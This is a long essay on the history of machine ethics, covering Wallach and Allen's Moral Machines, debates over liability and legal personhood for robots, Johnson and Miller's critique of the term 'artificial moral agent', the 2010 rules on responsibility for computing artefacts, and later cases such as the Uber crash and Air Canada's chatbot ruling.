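Wallach and Allen drew a chart with two axes, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. In an article for the student magazine Yale Scientific, written with Wallach's help, Sherwin Yu explained that autonomy is what a technology has the power to do, and that ethical sensitivity reflects the inputs it can use in making decisions. A hammer has neither, while a thermostat is sensitive to temperature and can turn on a furnace or a fan.

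Machines low in both autonomy and sensitivity to values have operational morality, and machines further along these two axes have functional morality. Full moral agency, of the kind people have, lies at the far end of both axes.

The table adds the driverless train and the software that blocked Allen's card. The positions of both are inferred from Allen and colleagues' descriptions, and the last column is entirely inference.

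| Technology | What it can do by itself | What it can take into account | Oversight that seems to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Nothing | Nothing | Ordinary law for the user, and product safety rules in case the head flies off |
| Thermostat | Turn on a furnace or a fan | Temperature | A safety standard, and a cut-off that works if the thermostat fails |
| Driverless train | Carry passengers without a driver | Signals and speed, but not who is on the track | Independent approval before it enters service, a closed track, and investigation of accidents |
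| Fraud software | Block a customer's purchases | Patterns of spending, but not whether the customer is stranded | A person who can quickly lift the block, and regular checks on how many honest customers it stops |

The train and the fraud software are fairly close together on the chart because both act without asking anyone and have little or no ethical sensitivity. But the train can kill people, while a phone call corrected the credit card company's mistake. The chart doesn't show how severe or reversible the harm is, which would probably matter more to a regulator than autonomy or ethical sensitivity.

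The line between operational and functional morality is also hard to draw. According to Yu, Wallach thought the most advanced machines had only operational morality. Yu gives the example of a robot caregiver whose designers can foresee that a patient might refuse her medication and can program the response. The Andersons, who had built such a program, thought the designers of an eldercare robot could not anticipate everything it would face. If specialists disagree about a medication reminder, a law that relied on the distinction would cause many disputes.

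A machine can cross the threshold even if nobody changes its software. In his Philosophy Now editorial, Wallach put the threshold at the point where designers can no longer predict how a system will behave with new inputs. That point depends on the surroundings as much as on the machine. Suppose an operator uses a metro's control system to run trams in a shopping street. The designers planned for signals and platforms, but the trams meet cyclists, delivery vans and children. Only someone who monitors where operators use their systems would notice the change.

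Programs that give advice can gain autonomy in a similar way. Wallach described how in a 2008 article in *AI & Society*, using the example of software from Apache Medical Systems that gave hospitals information on managing high-risk, high-cost patients. The doctor still makes the decision, but the computer keeps an audit trail that a lawyer can obtain. A doctor who ignores the advice and loses the patient will have to explain that choice, so Wallach expected doctors to grow uncomfortable about ignoring it and, for fear of lawsuits, to come to rely on such programs as if they were autonomous.

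### The last chapter: the singularity

"Dangers, Rights, and Responsibilities" is the last of the book's 12 chapters. Wallach read long passages from it in a December 2008 talk to a colloquium on the "Law of Futuristic Persons" (published as Wallach 2010). The chapter begins with invented headlines, including one about robots marching on Washington for their civil rights and another about the United Nations debating a ban on self-replicating AI. Wallach and Allen then remark that few people had written about building moral decision-making into robots, while there was a great deal of writing on speculative futures.

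The first of the chapter's three parts discusses the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machines suddenly surpass human intelligence, and how to ensure that such machines would be friendly to people. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec expected computers to match human intelligence between 2020 and 2050. Wallach considered this a matter for intense debate, and Allen (2011), in *The Future of Moral Machines*, said he was sceptical.

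Their doubts affected what they thought people should do about it. Wallach argued in his 2008 article that researchers would have to meet countless challenges before they came close, and so would have many chances to adjust or abandon their work. He wanted them to build in values and controls that a system could hardly override, and to limit machines' capacity to reproduce. He also cited the computer scientist Jordan Pollack, who thought AI less dangerous than engineered pathogens because making computers takes a large infrastructure, and people could stop a threat by interfering with the supply chain.

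This is reasonable if progress is gradual and the danger is visible in time. It also needs a government or company willing to interrupt a profitable supply chain, and Wallach did not say who that would be. Reviewing Wallach and Allen in December 2009, the Bayesian Investor blogger called them "complacent" about superhuman AI and thought they had concentrated on software much less intelligent than people.

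### The last chapter: liability and legal personhood

The middle part of the chapter covers liability, moral agency, rights and duties. Wallach told the colloquium that most theorists did not think it a great leap from treating corporations as legal persons to treating machines the same way. He expected debates about when a robot qualified as a legal person. He also thought society might start treating machines this way without deciding to, through no-fault insurance and other mechanisms that in practice pass responsibility to the machine.

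In his article for AI & Society, Wallach expected that in the near term responsibility would stay with the people and institutions that develop and sell smart machines. Operators would share it when they directed a machine to do something illegal or immoral. Existing law on product safety and dangerous practices gave courts a framework, but fault is hard to prove when machines are complex. Investigators needed a great deal of time and money to establish that small O-rings had destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Wallach predicted that companies would stress such difficulties and argue for no-fault insurance and legal status for machines, because both would limit the companies' liability.

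Wallach shrewdly saw that legal personhood might appeal to manufacturers whether or not any machine deserved it. No-fault insurance pays an injured person without requiring her to prove who made the mistake, which is valuable if nobody can reconstruct it. Legal personhood helps her only if the robot has money or an insurance policy. Neither gives the manufacturer much reason to correct the fault unless the insurer raises its premium or a regulator orders a recall.

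Wallach also considered whether people could punish a machine. A robot won't mind being turned off unless engineers have designed it to. He suggested that a system might treat a loss of power, or slower access to new information, as a failure to achieve its goals, and so avoid the ethical lapses that led to those penalties. This is closer to training than to holding anyone responsible, and it would not help the victim.

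Wallach and Allen concluded that questions of accountability after the event are important but "do not provide obvious solutions" to the technical challenge of building moral machines. Danielson disagreed in his review. He pointed out that "black box" data recorders were standard in aeroplanes and increasingly common in trucks but rare in private cars, even though car accidents were the leading cause of accidental death. He explained the difference by ownership. A company that owns a fleet of trucks may want evidence of what its drivers did, but someone who drives her own car has little interest in installing a device that could provide evidence against her.

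An engineer can't decide what data recorder to build until she knows who will be responsible for a crash and who will own the data. The same applies to robots. A hospital that is liable for what its medication robot does will want a log of every refusal and decision, but one that can pass the liability to the patient may prefer not to keep a log. In Danielson's view, the rules of responsibility come before the engineering, whereas Wallach and Allen mostly treated them as something to sort out afterwards.

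### The last chapter: "Embrace, Reject, or Regulate"

In the final part, on public policy, Wallach and Allen expected political factors to matter more than theories of machine intelligence in deciding who is accountable for robots and whether governments restrict some kinds of research. They called accountability "a tricky but manageable issue" and illustrated it with an example from Peter Norvig, Google's director of research.

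Norvig imagines that robots drive half the cars in the United States and that annual road deaths fall from roughly 42,000 to 31,000. He asks whether anyone would reward the companies that sell these cars, or whether the companies would face 10,000 lawsuits over deaths blamed on robot drivers.

Wallach and Allen did not explain where the 10,000 comes from, but the figures work if each half of the cars originally accounted for half the deaths and the human drivers are no safer than before:

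- deaths from cars that people still drive: 42,000 ÷ 2 = 21,000
- deaths from cars that robots drive: 31,000 − 21,000 = 10,000
- deaths avoided: 21,000 − 10,000 = 11,000

On these assumptions, robots cause less than half as many deaths as the drivers they replaced, and their makers face about one lawsuit for each remaining death.

Liability law handles this badly because it counts the deaths but not the lives saved. The families of the 10,000 dead know whom to sue, but the 11,000 people who would have died don't know it, and nobody pays the manufacturer on their behalf. The law also concentrates the cost. Without robot cars, the claims for 21,000 deaths would have fallen on thousands of drivers and their insurers. With them, a few companies would face all the claims against robot cars. If each claim cost $1 million (an invented figure), those companies would owe $10 billion a year for a product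 that had saved 11,000 lives. A cautious company might decide not to sell it, which would lead to more deaths.

Wallach and Allen answered that any new technology faces this problem. A heart drug can reduce the overall death rate while its side effects kill some patients, and drug companies have learned to cope with lawsuits. Only some suits against robot manufacturers would have merit. Existing laws, regulations, insurance and precedents would help protect companies from frivolous ones, and the companies would petition legislatures for more help if they needed it.

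The drug comparison leaves out regulatory approval. In the United States, a company must satisfy a regulator that its drug is safe and effective before selling it, so by the time a patient can sue, the regulator has already weighed the lives saved against the side effects. The equivalent for cars would be a body that decides whether robot drivers are good enough before they take over half the traffic. That body would also need crash records from the companies, because otherwise nobody could tell whether robot drivers had caused the fall in deaths.

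The total also gives no information about individual deaths. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 people died because one company had ignored a known fault in its brakes. Its cars might still be safer than human drivers on average, but the victims' families would have a good case, and a law that rewarded companies only for the total would let the fault continue. But Wallach's point about the Challenger suggests that many families with a good case would be unable to prove it. The passage is about protecting industry from bad lawsuits and offers much less to victims with valid claims.

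Yu reports a later version in which self-driving cars have 50% fewer accidents than human drivers. Wallach wanted an answer partly for commercial reasons. He thought the public would worry about letting robots into daily life unless someone settled who was liable, and that settling it would open new markets.

The rest of the passage Wallach read is about whether robots themselves could be liable or have rights. He and Allen thought both questions "futuristic" compared with the aims of their book, but they discussed them because others already had. The usual punishments require an agent that feels pain, values its freedom or owns property. Allen and Wallach argued that anyone who thinks machines will never meet these conditions can still want them to make decisions with some moral sense, just as a chess program can win a tournament without getting credit for it.

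They expected robot rights to develop slowly, much as the animal rights movement had, perhaps starting with rules on how researchers may treat robots. Wallach added in his talk that if engineers ever built robots capable of pleasure and pain, people would call for review boards like those that approve experiments on animals. These passages describe the institutions needed to protect robots from people in more detail than other passages describe those needed to protect people from robots.

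Wallach and Allen ended by predicting that legislatures would probably face demands to restrict AI research or ban the development of sophisticated systems long before any considered rights for robots. They thought the difficulty for legislators, judges and officials would be separating the social problems that need attention from those based on speculative projections.

### How much they asked of regulators

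Allen, Wallach and Smit asked for very little oversight. According to its contents list, Wallach and Allen's book (2009) has 11 chapters on whether and how to build moral machines, followed by one on dangers and responsibilities. Public policy is a third of that last chapter. The book's abstract is about engineers' decisions and doesn't mention regulation. The epilogue, "(Ro)bot Minds and Human Ethics", turns to what the project can teach people about their own morality.

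A post on their blog a month before publication is more revealing. Wallach and Allen (2008) listed six strategies for preventing robots from harming people and estimated how likely each was to work. Two of them restrict what people may do with the machines:

- *Keep them in "stupid situations"*, where designers can predict the consequences of every decision. They rated the chances "extremely low", because engineers were already building systems they could not always predict, and the strategy would require an immediate halt to the development of computers and robots.
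- *Keep dangerous weapons away from them*. Their verdict was "too late". They cited a semi-autonomous cannon that had killed nine South African soldiers and wounded 14 in October 2007.

The other four are work for engineers. Wallach and Allen thought that programming robots with rules such as Asimov's had a moderate chance of success, as did giving them a single principle such as the greatest good for the greatest number. They thought educating a robot like a child was promising but needed breakthroughs, and that giving robots empathy and social skills would help the other methods work. They also thought commercial and military pressure made the development of these robots hard to stop.

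Allen, Wallach and Smit gave up too quickly on restricting computers to predictable situations. Restricting every computer this way would mean stopping development, but a regulator could impose the rule on one kind of machine at a time. Danielson pointed out that this is already common. Factories and mines separate their robots from most people, and lifts, which are a kind of robot train, avoid the trolley problem because their shafts keep people off the track. Surgical robots work in medicine, a field with strict ethical constraints, because a surgeon controls them throughout. He also showed that a machine can reduce oversight without being autonomous. When Los Angeles put robotic arms on its rubbish trucks, the city no longer needed the second crew member, who might have noticed what the driver couldn't see.

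Wallach and Allen conceded that it might not be too late to restrict which weapons robots carry or where armies may use them, which is a modest request to governments. In his AI & Society article, Wallach also asked which areas would need regulation and oversight, and how to manage this without interfering with scientific progress. He had first raised the question in 2003, but he did not propose an oversight body until after the book.

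There was a fair case for restraint in 2008, since hardly any of the machines in question existed and a legislature acting on the headlines would have regulated fictional robots. But the warning against speculation fits badly with another claim in the book. Tony Beavers, who reviewed Wallach and Allen for Philosophy Now, quotes their prediction that within a few years a computer system would cause a catastrophe by making a decision "independent of human oversight". Anyone who believed this had reason to ask in advance who would investigate the catastrophe and who could order the operators of similar systems to switch them off. Those questions don't depend on the singularity or on robot rights.

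Most reviewers did not pursue the point. Beavers thought Wallach and Allen had shown without alarm that it was time to consider how to teach robots right from wrong. He described the last chapter as speculation about whether the programmer or the robot is at fault, which leaves out the company that sold the robot and the hospital or army that used it. In Times Higher Education, John Gilbey found the discussion of remotely operated weapons chilling, and took the book's message to be that existing ethical thought and new technical work could prevent the nightmares of fiction. He did not mention regulators. In Library Journal, Leslie Armour agreed that robots could balance goals and risks within limits people find acceptable, and recommended the book to every library.

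Stephen Cave of the Financial Times was more worried about the law than Wallach and Allen, who thought the courts could manage for some time with the law they had. In his review, quoted by the bookseller Schweitzer, he wrote, "When machines go it alone, accountability disappears - and with it the rule of law." He went on to present the book as an attempt to persuade robots to do the right thing. Well-behaved robots would cause fewer accidents, but somebody would still have to answer for those that remained.

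## Whether moral machines would weaken human responsibility, 2008–2014

Stephen Cave feared that accountability would disappear once machines acted alone. Some computer ethicists worried more specifically that people would help it disappear by calling the machines moral agents. A company that has sold a "moral agent" can say after an accident that the agent made the decision. *Un-making artificial moral agents* (2008), by the computer ethicist Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Keith Miller, made the argument behind this worry. Among criticisms of machine ethics, theirs matters most for oversight, because an overseer needs somebody to question.

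Johnson and Miller were answering the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders, who had argued in 2004 that a program can be a moral agent without having a mind. For Floridi and Sanders, whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer chooses to look at. At a suitable level, a program is an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can do moral good or harm. Floridi and Sanders held that such a program can be accountable for harm, as its source, without being responsible for it in the sense of deserving blame. They suggested modifying, disconnecting or deleting harmful programs.

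### The objection, step by step

Johnson and Miller's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can describe a computer system that acts by itself in more than one way. The debate is a struggle over which description they will adopt, and no discovery about the machine will settle it.
2. Floridi and Sanders's description is useful for some purposes, but it leaves out the people who make and run the system.
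3. Those people remain part of the system. They chose its task, wrote its rules and put it to work.
4. A description that hides them is dangerous when the question is who should answer for harm.
5. On questions of agency and responsibility, people should therefore describe computer systems in ways that keep them tethered to the humans who create and deploy them.

Johnson holds that a computer system is a moral entity, because designers and users put their intentions into it, but not a moral agent, because it does not form intentions to act.

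Suppose a hospital buys a medication robot like the Andersons' EthEl, but one that learns. A woman with a heart condition often refuses her evening pill and then takes it an hour later, so the robot learns to wait longer before e-mailing the doctor. One night she does not take the pill at all, and a nurse finds that she has had a stroke.

Under Floridi and Sanders's description, the program is an agent that weighed the patient's wishes against her safety and waited too long. The hospital can delete the program, but that does not help the patient. The manufacturer can point out that every component worked, and the doctor can point out that she never received an e-mail.

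Under Johnson and Miller's description, an investigator has much more to examine, because several people could have chosen differently. Engineers let the program lengthen the wait and did not set an upper limit. Someone at the hospital bought the robot without asking about this, and perhaps a manager cancelled the evening round because the robot was there.

The argument is weakest where it moves from describing machines as agents to warning that this would weaken human responsibility. That warning is a prediction about how judges, managers and journalists will behave, and the law already deals with more than one agent at a time. A court can treat a corporation as a legal person and still send a director to prison, so it could presumably call a hospital's robot an agent and still make the hospital pay damages.

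But the term "moral agent" does seem to mislead people. Kenneth Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, wrote that moral agency is conceptually linked to accountability. Parthemore and Whitby (2012), in *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts*, defined a moral agent as one whom people can appropriately hold responsible, and noted that Wallach used the term differently. They held that to be a moral agent, a machine must do the right thing for the right reasons, and must also be in some sense alive and conscious of itself. They allowed that people may sometimes do well to treat a machine as if it were a moral agent, though it is not one.

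### Pritchard on growing up

In *Moral Machines?* (2012), a response to Wallach and Allen's book, the philosopher Michael Pritchard also took the term "artificial moral agent" to mean a machine that can itself be held morally accountable for what it does. The book claimed less than this for any machine that engineers could soon build. Pritchard's reading is good evidence for Johnson and Miller's argument, since he was a careful reader writing in an academic journal.

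Pritchard's own objection was about moral development. Wallach and Allen talked seriously about making gradual progress towards full moral agents, though they did not claim that such agents were close. Pritchard pointed out that children also become moral agents gradually, and that we take their upbringing very seriously because of the responsibilities they will have as adults. He asked whether anyone could give a comparable account of the moral education of a half-formed machine.

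Parents answer for much of what their child does, and the law transfers responsibility to the child over several years, on the assumption that she is learning to understand it. The hospital's robot also learns, but there is no set age at which it becomes fair to blame the robot instead of its maker. If responsibility ever passed to the robot, somebody would have to decide when, and the manufacturer would benefit from an early date.

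In his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Peter Danielson had suggested dogs as a better comparison. People trust dogs to follow some rules under some temptations, and their owners remain responsible for them. He thought experience with such lesser moral agents would be more useful for the foreseeable future than a full model of human ethics. By this comparison, a robot's learning doesn't excuse anyone, because dogs also learn and their owners are still responsible.

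### Machines that learn

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that if a machine learns, changing its own behaviour as it operates, its makers may be unable to predict or control what it does, so nobody can fairly be blamed for its actions. He called this the responsibility gap.

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, imagined an agent whose behaviour is controlled by a table. They argued that if the agent cannot alter the table, it is not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. Even if the agent can rewrite the whole table and meets every condition Floridi and Sanders had set, they argued, the designer keeps a strong moral responsibility.

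The care robot shows why this is plausible. The engineers may not have foreseen that it would learn to wait three hours for this patient, but they knew it would learn how long to wait and could have set a limit.

Johnson and Merel Noorman put the point more generally in Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017). They argued that any responsibility gap would result from people's decisions to release machines without knowing how they would behave and without arranging for anyone to answer for them, not from the complexity of the technology. Johnson and Noorman wanted developers to settle questions of responsibility early, because a finished design may rule out some ways of assigning it.

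They were also wary of loose uses of the word "autonomous". Engineers applied it to the newest military drones because the drones could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by themselves, which is very different from choosing whom to attack. An operator still had to watch the aircraft in unusual conditions, and so had to be able to understand what it was doing.

Tracing everything back to people has its limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* discusses the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's view that technologies shape what people perceive and do. A search engine, for instance, influences what its users see by how it orders results. In the hospital, the doctor hears nothing and assumes that her patient has taken the pill. It would be unfair to blame her as if the robot had played no part in that belief. But the robot's part in it is a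 reason to look harder at whoever designed the e-mails, and does not make the robot itself a better target for blame.

### Yampolskiy and Brundage

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach* (2013) that attempts to let machines make ethical decisions, or to give them rights, were misguided. He reasoned that people have never agreed on an ethical theory and often behave badly, so a machine that matched them would also behave badly. He wanted machines that are safe and obey the law, and he challenged researchers to build systems that could prove their own safety even while improving themselves.

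His objection applies more strongly to some machine ethicists than to others. Allen and his co-authors had already recognized that matching human conduct may not be good enough, the Andersons had refused to let machines act where ethicists disagree, and Bringsjord and his colleagues also wanted proofs. It is also hard to define "safe" without any ethics. A robot that always e-mails the doctor at a patient's first refusal is safer for her heart but violates her right to refuse, so whoever writes the safety requirement has to choose between the two.

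Winfield, Michael, Pitt and Evers (2019), in *Machine Ethics*, later answered the related complaint that so-called ethical robots are merely very safe ones. They argued that a passer-by who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole keeps her safe and also does something good. They conceded that robots have no intentions, but said that an ethical robot carries out the good intentions of its designers. This is a reasonable defence of the word "ethical", and it gives the moral credit to people, which makes it difficult to blame the robots instead.

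Yampolskiy was more specific about oversight than most machine ethicists. He proposed review boards of AI experts that would examine each research proposal and decide whether it concerned ordinary AI for a particular task or might lead to general intelligence. Research that could lead to an uncontrolled general intelligence would lose its funding or face a partial or complete ban, with an exception for work on safety. The idea had a precedent in the boards that universities already used to approve experiments on human subjects.

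Such a board would not help the woman in the hospital, however, because it would classify the medication robot as ordinary AI and let the project proceed. It would also have difficulty overseeing a company that paid for its own research.

Miles Brundage, then a doctoral student at Arizona State University, was less hostile. In *Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2014) he accepted that ethical programming may make good behaviour more likely in some situations. He argued that it can never guarantee good behaviour, because ethics contains conflicts that no rule resolves, computers have limited time and memory, and the world is too complicated for a machine to foresee every result of its actions.

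He then argued that ethical machines would not be enough to ensure good results for society, even if researchers solved all the technical problems. This is probably the more important point for governance. A medication robot could treat each patient impeccably while the hospital used it to justify dismissing half the night staff. Improving the robot's principles would not help, because the hospital made that decision.

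### Allen and Wallach's defence

Allen himself raised the worry about responsibility in a New York Times column at Christmas 2011. The blog Moral Machines (2012) quotes him asking whether talk of artificial moral agents overreaches, and so contributes to "our own dehumanization", less human autonomy and lower barriers to warfare. He answered that he took such worries seriously but thought pessimists about technology had been exaggerating them for centuries. He believed a ban might work for weapons but would not keep increasingly autonomous robots out of homes and elder care.

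The next year he and Wallach published a chapter in the collection *Robot Ethics* called "Moral Machines: Contradiction in Terms or Abdication of Human Responsibility?" The title names two quite different charges against machine ethics. The chapter defends the field against its critics and also touches on Friendly AI.

The charge of contradiction is that a moral machine is impossible because only a being with a mind can be moral. Wallach and Allen answered this well in a passage of their book that Winfield and his colleagues quote, where they allowed that words such as "cognisant" may apply to machines only metaphorically. Parthemore and Whitby could accept this and still deny that the machine was a moral agent, so the dispute is mostly about the word "moral".

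Wallach had already written that developers and sellers would remain responsible, at least in the near term, so he and Allen were not trying to excuse manufacturers. But Johnson and Miller's complaint was about the effect of the language, whatever its users intended, so Wallach's statement does not answer it.

Allen addressed the burden of proof most clearly in an exchange under his essay on the National Humanities Center's site. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy had written that people should not try to build machines that follow moral principles, because people don't work that way. He gave the example of negligence, which he said no general criteria determine, so the law leaves juries to decide it case by case. Allen replied that he sympathised with much of this, but that even if full moral agency was the wrong goal, it would take "a much more detailed case about the potential risks" to persuade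 him that nobody should attempt something more limited.

Allen's defence is a fair reply to Dancy, but it is weaker against Johnson and Miller, who could accept his limited machine as long as nobody called it an agent when deciding legal responsibility. It also doesn't answer Brundage's point that success would be insufficient, or provide the account of moral development that Pritchard wanted.

Another commenter, who claimed to have headed an engineering department for over thirty years, thought the discussion naive. The commenter expected companies to ask how a product affected their liability, how they could cheaply reduce it and what the public would think, and expected their lawyers to decide. If the commenter was even partly right, the label "moral agent" would appeal to companies for the reason Johnson and Miller feared.

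### The five rules of 2010

Miller also worked on a remedy, leading a group called the Ad Hoc Committee for Responsible Computing in writing a short statement of who is responsible for computer systems. The group, made up of philosophers, computer scientists, practitioners and lawyers, began the statement at a workshop in March 2010 (Miller 2011, *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*). *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts* (Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf 2012) gives the text of version 27, by which time more than 50 people from nine countries had signed. No organisation owned the document, and ordinary users could sign it as well as professionals.

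The rules use the term "sociotechnical system" for a machine together with the people, customs, laws and infrastructure around it. The last column of the table applies each rule to the invented hospital case.

| Rule | What it requires | The care robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People who design, develop or deploy a computing artefact are morally responsible for it and its foreseeable effects. They share this with others who do the same or who knowingly use it. | The engineers and the hospital both answer for the missing e-mail. |
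| 2 | Nobody's responsibility shrinks simply because more people are involved. Each person answers for effects that she could reasonably foresee. | An engineer who knew that the wait had no upper limit can't hide behind her colleagues. |
| 3 | People who knowingly use an artefact are morally responsible for that use. | The doctor answers for relying on the robot, if she knew how it worked. |
| 4 | People can act responsibly only if they make a reasonable effort to consider the sociotechnical systems around the artefact. | The hospital must think about the robot and its night staffing together. |
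| 5 | People who design, develop, deploy, promote or evaluate an artefact should not deceive users about it, its foreseeable effects or the systems around it. | A salesman may not promise that the robot always calls the doctor. |

Rule 2 responds to what Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of "many hands". The committee denied that responsibility is a "zero-sum game", in which each person's share shrinks as more people become involved. An engineer's responsibility depends on what she did and what she could foresee, so hiring more people doesn't change it. If responsibility for the stroke were instead a fixed quantity split equally among 100 people who had worked on the robot, each would bear 1%. Bringing in another 100 subcontractors would cut each share to 0.5%, and a big enough project would leave everyone with almost no responsibility.

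This seems right about blame, but compensation is different. If a court awards the woman $1 million, the payments have to add up to $1 million. Some legal systems get close to rule 2 by letting a victim collect the full sum from any one of the people at fault, who must then recover the others' shares. Without such a rule, the woman could have to collect a small payment from each of 200 people, even if each accepted full moral responsibility.

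The word "knowingly" in rule 3 protects people who don't know what a machine is doing. Grodzinsky and colleagues give the example of software that attackers use to flood a website with traffic. Attackers usually install it secretly on other people's computers, and the owners are not to blame. In 2010, however, supporters of WikiLeaks deliberately installed such software to punish financial companies that had cut off the site's funding, so rule 3 made them responsible. By the same reasoning, the patient is not at fault for trusting a robot that somebody else placed in her room.

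For rule 5, they recall that Intel played down an error in one of its chips until protests from engineers forced it to replace the faulty chips for free.

The largest weakness is the word "foreseeable", because an engineer who never investigates what her program might learn will foresee very little. Rule 4 partly closes this loophole by requiring a reasonable effort, though somebody still has to decide what is reasonable. The rules also had no means of enforcement. Grodzinsky and colleagues found it ironic that most software developers disclaim all warranties even when customers use the software as intended. They admitted that the public might trust computing professionals less if the profession resisted the rules. Wallach (2013), in *Engineering for Responsibility*, listed all five rules in a talk.

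### Later critics, and some real cases

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins reopened the dispute in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). They examined six reasons machine ethicists had given for building moral machines: that they are inevitable, would prevent harm, would earn public trust, would prevent immoral use, would reason better than people, and would teach us about human morality. They found none of these reasons good enough, and argued that developers should not put such machines on the market until someone supplied better reasons. They wanted a detailed case from the builders, whereas Allen had asked the critics for a detailed case against limited moral machines.

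Winfield and colleagues, who favour research on ethical machines, gave up one of the six reasons. They counted only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in laboratories and with very limited ethics, and wrote that these robots were in no sense better than people at moral reasoning. They also wanted technical standards and procedures for investigating accidents before anyone used such machines in the real world.

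By then an accident had complicated Johnson and Miller's prediction. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety practices and found that the software's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The prosecutor decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment.

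This did not require anyone to call the car a moral agent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for the human operator who takes the blame for a system she has little control over. Tethering a machine to people is therefore only part of the remedy. A hospital and its supplier can follow Johnson and Miller's advice about language and still escape responsibility if the blame falls on the nearest person, such as the doctor or the night nurse. Rule 2 is more useful here because it makes the engineers' responsibility independent of the driver's.

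Air Canada tried something like the excuse that Johnson and Miller feared, and lost. Its chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which was false. When he took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, it denied liability for what the chatbot had told him. In 2024 the tribunal member took this as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called it "a remarkable submission", and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars. The ruling supports Wallach and Allen's confidence that courts could cope with existing law. But the case was easy because Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The family of a woman whose robot had gradually learned to wait longer would find it much harder to prove what went wrong.

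California has now written the objection into law. Since January 2026, a defendant there who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This is very close to what Johnson and Miller wanted, and it covers both medication robots and newer software agents that carry out tasks for their users. Defendants can still dispute whether they could have foreseen the harm, so the manufacturer of the care robot could argue that nobody expected it to wait three hours. The family's lawyers would then need the records of how the robot had learned, which probably only the manufacturer would have.

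## Wallach's proposals for monitoring and oversight, 2010–2013

What people can do after a robot causes an accident depends a good deal on arrangements made beforehand, such as requiring the manufacturer to keep records that a family could use in court. From about 2010, Wendell Wallach wrote more and more about who should make such arrangements. Most of his proposals in these years were for people and institutions to carry out, but he did not give up on moral machines. In the abstract of one paper, he presented robots capable of moral decisions as one means of solving some of the problems robots would cause in homes and armies, and oversight committees as a means of dealing with the wider effects of new technology.

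### Responsibility and the rate of development

Wallach's article "From Robots to Techno Sapiens", published in the journal Law, Innovation and Technology in 2011, covers robots and neurotechnologies, which act on the brain. The following January, Wallach and Allen (2012) published a passage from it on their blog in *Wallach Article on Law, Ethics and Robotics*. In it, Wallach wrote that policy should be careful not to compromise the responsibility of the individual human agent. He argued that people who design, market and deploy robots should have to answer for what the robots do, and that society must reject any technology that robs people of their freedom of will. Both demands guard against excuses that leave nobody to answer for harm, such as a company blaming its robot or an offender blaming his brain implant.

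In 2008 Wallach had only predicted that developers and sellers would stay responsible for the time being, but by 2011 he wanted policy to ensure that they did.

In the same passage, Wallach compared technological development to an economy, which can stagnate or overheat. He thought the central role of ethics, law and public policy would be to modulate how fast people develop and deploy these technologies. His case for restraint should appeal to developers too, because he argued that if companies compromise on safety, there will be disasters, and the reaction to a disaster can hold back a technology in irrational ways.

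Wallach named no instrument for robotics equivalent to a central bank's power to raise interest rates when an economy overheats, and he was unsure whether existing policy could manage the combined effects of several technologies developing at once. He was also less sure about the pace of change than he later became. He thought there might be plenty of time to consider new mechanisms if discovery continued at the same rate, but that foresight would become much more pressing if development was accelerating.

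### "Engineering for Responsibility"

On 20 May 2013 Wallach spoke at a conference in Arizona on the governance of emerging technologies. He began with the commercial case for machine ethics, arguing that robots that took ethical considerations into account would open new markets, while robots that ignored human laws and values would lead to demands for regulation. In this argument, regulation is mainly a response to failed engineering, but he spent the rest of the talk giving reasons for oversight even when the engineering is good.

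Wallach wanted to protect the principle that a human agent, either a person or a company, is responsible for the harm caused by any technology they deploy, and may have to account for it or pay. He argued that increasing autonomy threatens this principle. Nobody can fully predict a complex system, and many people contribute to it, which were both familiar reasons by then. He took another reason from David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, who study how people and machines work together.

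On 6 December 1999, a Global Hawk, an unmanned American aircraft, went off a runway. Its nose collapsed, and the damage came to $5.3 million. Wallach (2013), in *Terminating the Terminator*, explained that the operators had misunderstood what the system was trying to do. He thought that blaming them and making the aircraft more autonomous could make it even harder for people and machines to coordinate. An investigator could easily have blamed the operators, but that would not have corrected a design they could not follow, so a clear line of responsibility is useful only if it leads to somebody who could have prevented the accident.

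Wallach proposed to "engineer for responsibility", both in the design of machines and through social engineering, by which he meant the deliberate design of rules and institutions. He gave the five rules from Keith Miller's committee as an example. In *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, Wallach and Marchant (2018) later predicted that if the law requires a responsible agent, manufacturers will avoid selling robots whose safety they can't guarantee.

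This would give companies a reason to be careful without requiring officials to approve each product. But it could also keep good products off the market, such as Peter Norvig's hypothetical robot cars.

Wallach also wanted what he called a governance mechanism to monitor two things:

- whether anyone has established lines of responsibility for new systems when they come into use
- whether a technology is about to cross a threshold that poses serious dangers

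An inspector could do much of the work on responsibility by reading contracts to see which company has agreed to pay for injuries and checking that it has insurance. Watching for thresholds is closer to forecasting, and Wallach did not define the thresholds. The talk also covered Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech who hoped to program robot soldiers to obey the laws of war better than people do. Wallach saw a need for a neutral party to monitor what such machines were likely to be capable of. An army that wants the machines, or a company that sells them, is badly placed to judge this.

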